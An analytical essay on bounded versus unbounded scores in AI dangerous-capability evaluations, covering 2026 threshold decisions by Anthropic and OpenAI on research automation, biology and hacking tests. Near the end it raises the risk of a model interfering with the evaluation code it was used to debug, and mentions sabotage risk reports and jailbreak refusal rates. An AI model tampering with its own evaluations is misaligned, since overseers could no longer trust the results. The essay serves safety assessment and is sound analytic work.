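The highest value of a bounded score is not an upper bound on risk. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, but that doesn't limit the harm a model could cause.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound instead. Their estimate of a model's danger is the most dangerous thing it has managed to do in any test. In the simplest version of their model, tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, and

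chance of detecting that a model has crossed the threshold = 1 − e^(−k × distance beyond the threshold)

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. If k is 2, evaluators have no chance of detecting a model exactly at the threshold, a 63% chance once it is half a unit beyond, and a 95% chance at 1.5 units. Such tests always lag behind the danger, which is another reason for a safety buffer.

The two views are compatible. A success proves that a model can do at least that much. To turn a failure into an upper bound, the developer has to argue that its elicitation was at least as good as an attacker's and that the real attack isn't easier than the test. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and skill than the lone attackers it stands in for. The developer needs this argument about people and resources whether the score is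 a logit margin or a pass rate.

Anterola and colleagues go a step further and base thresholds for misuse on expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the model's help, take the difference, and multiply it by a factor for how widely people can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, is lower for restricted access, and can be above 1 if the developer publishes the weights. The developer can learn something about the chance of success from a pass rate on a hacking test, but very little about the other terms.

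The same model can call for different release decisions depending on who gets access. For a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level with public access. They conclude that internal use clearly meets this standard and that restricted access might, if outside audits confirm that the restrictions work.

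The dollar figures are only illustrative. Most of the inputs are Anterola and colleagues' own guesses, and the calculation ignores the help that AI gives defenders. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from simple, common attacks such as phishing, where defenders' AI is probably most useful. Even without that harm, $18 billion a year would remain, so the conclusion about public access is more reliable than the exact total. They don't give a figure for biology because there are almost no past attacks to calibrate the model and no suitable test that covers the whole route to harm.

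### The case for bounded scores in commitments

A commitment has to be clear to people outside the company, and bounded scores help with this. An auditor can check a pass rate by recounting the passes. A developer can fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the cutoff before it sees any results. Most people will understand "two successes in ten attempts". An index that combines many tests is harder to check, because its scores can shift when someone adds a test. Anthropic's version of such an index uses different benchmarks from Epoch's, so outsiders can't compare its scores directly with the public ones.

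Anterola and colleagues chose a bounded rule for hacking. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the whole TLO attack at all with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. No model released before 2026 had done so. Anterola and colleagues preferred this rule to a cutoff such as 5% because a company would find it harder to dispute. The rule is also less sensitive to differences between evaluations. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts according to one report and 6 of 10 according to a later one. Both results trigger the rule, but only the second would have exceeded a 50% cutoff.

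Anterola and colleagues require the exact lower confidence bound on the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on a single lucky run. But that bound is above zero after any success (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so the rule requires only one success. This is reasonable, since one correctly graded success proves that the rate isn't zero. The bigger danger is missing a capable model, since ten failures in a row can't rule out a success rate as high as 25%. The developer should therefore make more than ten attempts.

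A yes-or-no rule also stops being useful once models meet it, because it treats 2 successes in 10 the same as 6 in 10. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a series of rules, with harder tests for more dangerous abilities. Each rule has to specify the token budget, because performance on TLO rose by up to 59% when models had 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with a larger budget could succeed with a model that failed the official test.

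People can still move the cutoff on a simple score, but the change is easy to see. *AusClinBench* raised its cutoff from 90% to 95% after some results were known, and acknowledges that this made it easier to conclude that models fail. Changes to thresholds written in words are harder to judge. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began revising its framework after Astra came close to one of its thresholds.

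According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI has since suggested basing shared capability thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has no upper limit, but it falls towards its minimum as models improve. It is also only distantly related to any particular harm. OpenAI accepts that scores of this kind don't guarantee that people can control a model.

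Developers can use both kinds of score. Unbounded scores help them see how fast models are approaching a danger level and decide how early to act. The commitment itself can be a pass rate on a fixed test, with the number of attempts and the token budget written down in advance. Developers should also specify when a harder test will replace it, because a rule that nobody updates will eventually rely on a saturated test.

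## What have developers decided when their tests were saturated?

When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model passed most of the tests the company had been using to show that its models were below a capability threshold. A model that failed these "rule-out" tests clearly lacked the capability, but passing them meant only that the model needed a closer look. Anthropic turned to other evidence and released the model in February. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made several similar decisions about capabilities in AI research, biology and hacking.

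### The research tests for Claude Opus 4.6

The hardest decision was whether a model had crossed the threshold for AI research. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, that meant being able to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model crossed the threshold, the company would have to argue in detail that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

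The table shows the main automated results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model.

| Test | Cutoff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making low-level computing code run faster | 100 times as fast | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) | Yes |
| Making the training code of a small language model run faster | 4 times as fast | 34 times | Yes |
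| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 22.0 | Yes |
| Getting a weaker model to do well at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 | Yes |
| A second set of research tasks (weighted average) | 0.6 | 0.612 | Yes |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | Error below 5.3 | 5.86 | No |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% | No |

Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" this level of autonomy, and said it would probably stop using them.

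The unbounded scores were no more useful than the bounded ones for ruling out a dangerous capability. Anthropic had chosen a fourfold speed-up of the training code as a level that a model would need to reach before it could do much for AI research. A 34-fold speed-up is above that cutoff, just as a fivefold one would be. An unbounded score can keep rising after a model passes the cutoff, but it no longer helps to rule the capability out. A higher cutoff would help only if someone could argue that a model below it couldn't do a researcher's job.

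The result for low-level code also depended heavily on elicitation. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up would take a person about 8 hours and a 300-fold one about 40. The model's best result was just short of the 8-hour level with the standard tools and well past the 40-hour level with the experimental tools. Anthropic took this as a sign that the tools, rather than the model's ability, might be limiting its performance.

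The same model narrowly failed a test for an easier threshold, solving an average of 21.2 out of 45 long software tasks against a cutoff of 22.5. This didn't affect the decision, because Anthropic had already adopted the safeguards that go with the easier threshold. But it shows that the names of the thresholds are a poor guide to which test a model will pass first.

### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic based its verdict about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the model's tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already.

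Several of the last five had given other answers that conflicted with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, so Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of Anthropic's risk report from the same month, notes that the company's risk estimate rested primarily on this survey, which had only 16 answers. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of staff, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of all staff answering yes. Anthropic also followed up only with the people who had said yes, which could lower the count but not raise it. It set no cutoff in advance, beyond expecting "many affirmative responses" for a model that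 had crossed the threshold.

The staff's reasons are more persuasive than the count. They said the model had trouble managing week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity, understanding the organisation's priorities and revising its plans when it learned something new. Anthropic also found that the model failed many real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A model has to do the whole job to "fully automate" it, so persistent failures at ordinary parts of the job are good evidence that it can't.

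Anthropic still described its position as a "gray zone" and expected that near-future models could well cross the threshold. It therefore prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. The company had promised this with the previous model, so that its safeguards wouldn't depend on such a subjective assessment. This seems a sensible way to handle an inconclusive result, at least when the extra safeguard is practical.

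### Speed-up scores after the cutoff

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, retains only the research tests with unbounded scores and the compiler test, which is bounded. Anthropic dropped the other bounded tests because they no longer distinguished recent models from each other. The table adds the February results for Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
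|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of training code | 34 | 50.7 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Speed-up of training code, harder version | – | – | 8.4 | 14.2 |
| Speed-up of low-level code (standard tools) | 190 | 372 | 431 | 449 |
| Compiler, complex tests | 65.8% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% |

These speed-ups measure how much faster the finished code runs, so a speed-up of 68.5 does not mean that people do research 68 times faster. A person would need about four to eight hours to make the training code four times as fast.

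On the original version of the training-code test, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are nearly tied. On the harder version, which starts from code that an expert has already optimised, Opus 5 achieves 1.7 times the speed-up of Mythos 5. One likely reason for the near tie on the original is that the computer limits how fast the code can run. If so, this unbounded score has a practical ceiling, and strong models have started to approach it.

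Anthropic no longer uses any of these results in its verdict. Opus 5 fell short on two tests, the compiler and the hard forecasting task. But Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which are similarly capable, had both passed the forecasting task, so Opus 5's failure there is weak evidence that it can't do research.

### A doubling in the pace of research

By July, Anthropic was also using a different threshold. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically for reasons that probably involved automated research. This is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold among the changes to the company's policy.

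For the second condition, Anthropic asks whether it can observe a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that is attributable to AI. It uses two kinds of evidence:

- **A capability index.** This is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic compares how fast its best models have risen on the index with the earlier trend.
- **Internal measures.** These include estimates of how much more productive staff are with AI, and records of how much of the company's research output involves it. Anthropic publishes only some of them, citing competition.

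Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. The width of that interval equals nearly seven months of progress at the earlier trend of about 16 points a year. Over half a year, that trend would add about 8 points and a doubled rate about 16, a difference smaller than the interval's width. The comparison may be somewhat more precise than this, because errors in different models' scores probably share some causes, but researchers still couldn't use it to detect a doubling quickly.

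A fast rise on the index isn't enough to cross the threshold either, because the doubling also has to last and to come from AI. Claude Mythos Preview rose well above the trend in April, but *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Anthropic based its decision on those interviews rather than on the score. The notes add that few suitable benchmarks remain unsaturated, which makes the index less precise.

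The internal measures have a different problem. In the February survey, the median member of staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by 100%, which sounds like a doubling already. But faster work on some tasks speeds up the whole only in part:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − share) + share / task speed-up)

Here the share is the fraction of the original working time spent on tasks the model speeds up. If the share is half, making those tasks 5 times as fast makes the whole process 1.67 times as fast, and making them 50 times as fast makes it 1.96 times as fast. No task speed-up would make the whole process more than twice as fast. Anthropic reports that its gains are mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, which is the situation this formula describes. An unbounded score for one kind of work can therefore keep rising while the effect on research as a whole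 stays below a fixed limit.

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 hadn't crossed the threshold. Its *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reaches the same conclusion using the same test and reports that external testing was consistent with it.

The verdict became much harder to defend in November, when METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold didn't apply. Zvi objects that nobody could be confident of this after reading METR's report. METR's estimate is for work with a different internal model, but Zvi considers that model reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capability.

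An estimate of 1.9 is so close to the cutoff of 2 that the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In February, Anthropic had to judge whether it could rule the capability out, so doubt counted in favour of more safeguards. Under the newer test, it has to judge whether it has observed a sustained doubling, and doubt counts against finding that the model has crossed the threshold. With METR's estimate, a company would have to say under the first standard that it can't rule out a doubling, but could correctly say under the second that it hasn't established one. This change in the burden of proof matters more for the decision than replacing a pass rate with an unbounded index.

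### Biology tests

Automated biology tests were also close to their limits, but trials with people could still inform a judgment. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked experts to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task with the model's help. Graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. The result would raise concern only if the average was below 1.8. Anthropic lowered this threshold from 4.5 after further analysis and advice from experts.

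| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

All three models stay on the safe side of both cutoffs, so changing the rule didn't change any verdict. The gaps between the models mean little, because participants who had more time made fewer critical failures, and the results can't show how much of the difference came from the models. Anthropic acknowledges this. It judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's higher biology threshold, but that this was less clear than it would have liked.

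By July, Anthropic was asking whether Opus 5 could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in biology and that Opus 5 was below the threshold.

Part of its evidence was a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 ran the project once and delivered all 30. Opus 5 ran it twice. It delivered 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, because it got stuck checking its own work.

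This experiment is closer to real research than a fixed set of questions, and the way Opus 5 failed is informative. But it consisted of only three runs, two of them with an early version of the model. Even if the two models were equally reliable, a single success in three runs would be Mythos 5's a third of the time. The comparison is therefore relevant but too small to separate the models with any confidence, and the precise score the developer used before could no longer separate them either.

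Anthropic found an easier way to separate recent models on one of its automated tests, which asks them to design RNA sequences. It used to report only the best design from each attempt. It now also reports the median design, which shows larger differences between the newest models. The best of many designs may be good even if most are poor, so the best score approaches its limit sooner than the median. Pass@30 differs from the single-attempt pass rate in a similar way.

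### Hacking tests without a cutoff

Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking when it released Opus 4.6, so saturated tests couldn't change a verdict on hacking. Anthropic reported that the model had saturated all of its hacking tests, scoring about 100% on Cybench with 30 attempts per challenge and 66% on CyberGym with one attempt. Anthropic seems to have used "saturated" loosely, since 66% is some way below the maximum.

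The single-attempt results on Cybench still showed progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 60%, Opus 4.5 79% and Opus 4.6 93%. The second gain is smaller than the first in percentage points (14 compared with 19) but larger in log-odds (1.26 compared with 0.92). A reader who looked only at the pass rates might have thought that progress was slowing, when Anthropic was warning that it was speeding up.

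Anthropic responded by speeding up its detection of misuse and said it might start blocking malicious traffic in real time. It cited internal tests and threat intelligence as well as the saturated scores. Without a cutoff, nobody outside the company could say in advance whether those results would lead to new safeguards.

### Steps completed and attacks completed

Later hacking tests give credit for partial progress, so attempts that fall short of complete success can receive different scores. One, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in a browser, and divides the work of exploiting each flaw into 16 stages. The table shows the results Anthropic published with Opus 5. The average number of stages comes from runs in which the testing software prompted models to continue if they stopped early. The count of complete exploits for Opus 5 also includes runs without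 this prompting, and the other models' counts probably do too.

| Model | Average stages reached, out of 16 | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of stages reached nearly doubled, while complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. Counting only complete exploits would have shown almost nothing before that jump. Counting stages gave some warning, since Opus 4.8 already reached about a third of them, but it didn't show how much complete exploits would increase. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also have almost equal stage averages, although Mythos 5 produced a third more complete exploits.

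Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, which fits the results for complete exploits better than the results for stages. It gave Opus 5 almost the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, but allowed people to use Opus 5 to find flaws in source code, because this helps programmers fix them.

TLO, the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, has the same two measures. The best models averaged 22 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and later in 6 of 10.

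An average of 22 steps over ten attempts could mean that every attempt stopped at step 22 and none succeeded, or that six succeeded and the other four stopped after about seven steps each. If the 3 complete attacks and the average of 22 come from the same ten attempts, the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. The average is useful for tracking weaker models that never complete the attack. Once a model can complete it, the number of complete attacks is a much better measure of the danger to a company with a similar network.

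The rise from 3 to 6 complete attacks is weak evidence that the true success rate changed. If the rate were the same in both sets of attempts, a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time, according to a standard exact test.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is called Critical. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. The definition includes no test score and doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

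On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out that its Astra model was at this level, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed there.

The first evidence in the September announcement was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra succeeded on these far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. When experts then directed Astra at a well-defended browser and operating system, it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

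The expert assessments were probably decisive. The saturated test covered known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown ones, so even a perfect, uncontaminated score would not have shown that Astra met it. The attacks Astra developed on real software are direct examples of what the threshold describes, so a few of them are much easier to interpret than a high score on a proxy. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system was enough to count as "many" systems.

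Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards, and it initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. OpenAI had accepted that Astra had the capability, so it had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Tests of safeguards also produce bounded scores. When testers tried to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and nothing else stopped them, an attacker with ten attempts would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once with Astra, compared with over 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate filters and account monitoring.

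Later decisions followed a similar pattern. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High threshold for AI self-improvement in November, making it the first model at that level that OpenAI had released outside the company. OpenAI had held back an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites as an example of a model that needed more time to meet its safety standards. Crossing a threshold didn't stop these releases by itself, but it raised the standard for safeguards, and a model that didn't yet meet that standard had to wait.

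### Which result would change the verdict?

Critics mostly accept the individual decisions but object to how the companies reach them. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought Anthropic was right to release the model, but that its process was breaking down and might not reach the right decision for Opus 5. By the time of Mythos 5.2, he said the verdicts came from gathering a lot of data and then going by overall impressions, though he thought most of them were good.

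Zvi's main complaint about biology is that Anthropic doesn't say which higher number would have triggered the next threshold. For Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. On the bounded score, none of the reports got more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold, and Zvi agrees, but a reader can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed that decision.

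The complaint is fair for many of these tests. Opus 5 reached or passed Anthropic's marks for notable performance on several biology tests, and the verdict stayed the same. But the complaint doesn't apply to the virology trial with Opus 4.6, where Anthropic had set a limit of 1.8 critical failures, or to another trial, where it had said in advance that it would need to see a significant improvement over the control group and at least some participants fully succeeding. Both rules use simple scores, and either could have produced a result unfavorable to the company.

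Zvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google couldn't rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. He often had no way to tell what the scores in Google's 217-page safety report meant. To interpret Google's statement that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", outsiders need to know both the thresholds and the results.

Anthropic partly answers this criticism by arguing that whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less if the company already applies the safeguards that threshold requires. For this reason, it treats its recent models as having crossed the lower biology threshold. This works well as long as the company acts as if they have crossed it. It doesn't help with the higher biology threshold or the threshold for doubling research, which Anthropic has concluded its models haven't crossed.

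Outsiders also have to trust the testing itself. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software used to evaluate the model and to analyse the results. The company thought the risk of the model interfering was low, but warned that staff may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand. A faulty or manipulated test could distort a pass rate as easily as a speed-up.

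The clearest change of mind in Anthropic's 2026 reports concerned the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions. The company rated this risk "very low" in July and "low", one step worse, by September. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour during hacking evaluations, not to a capability score.
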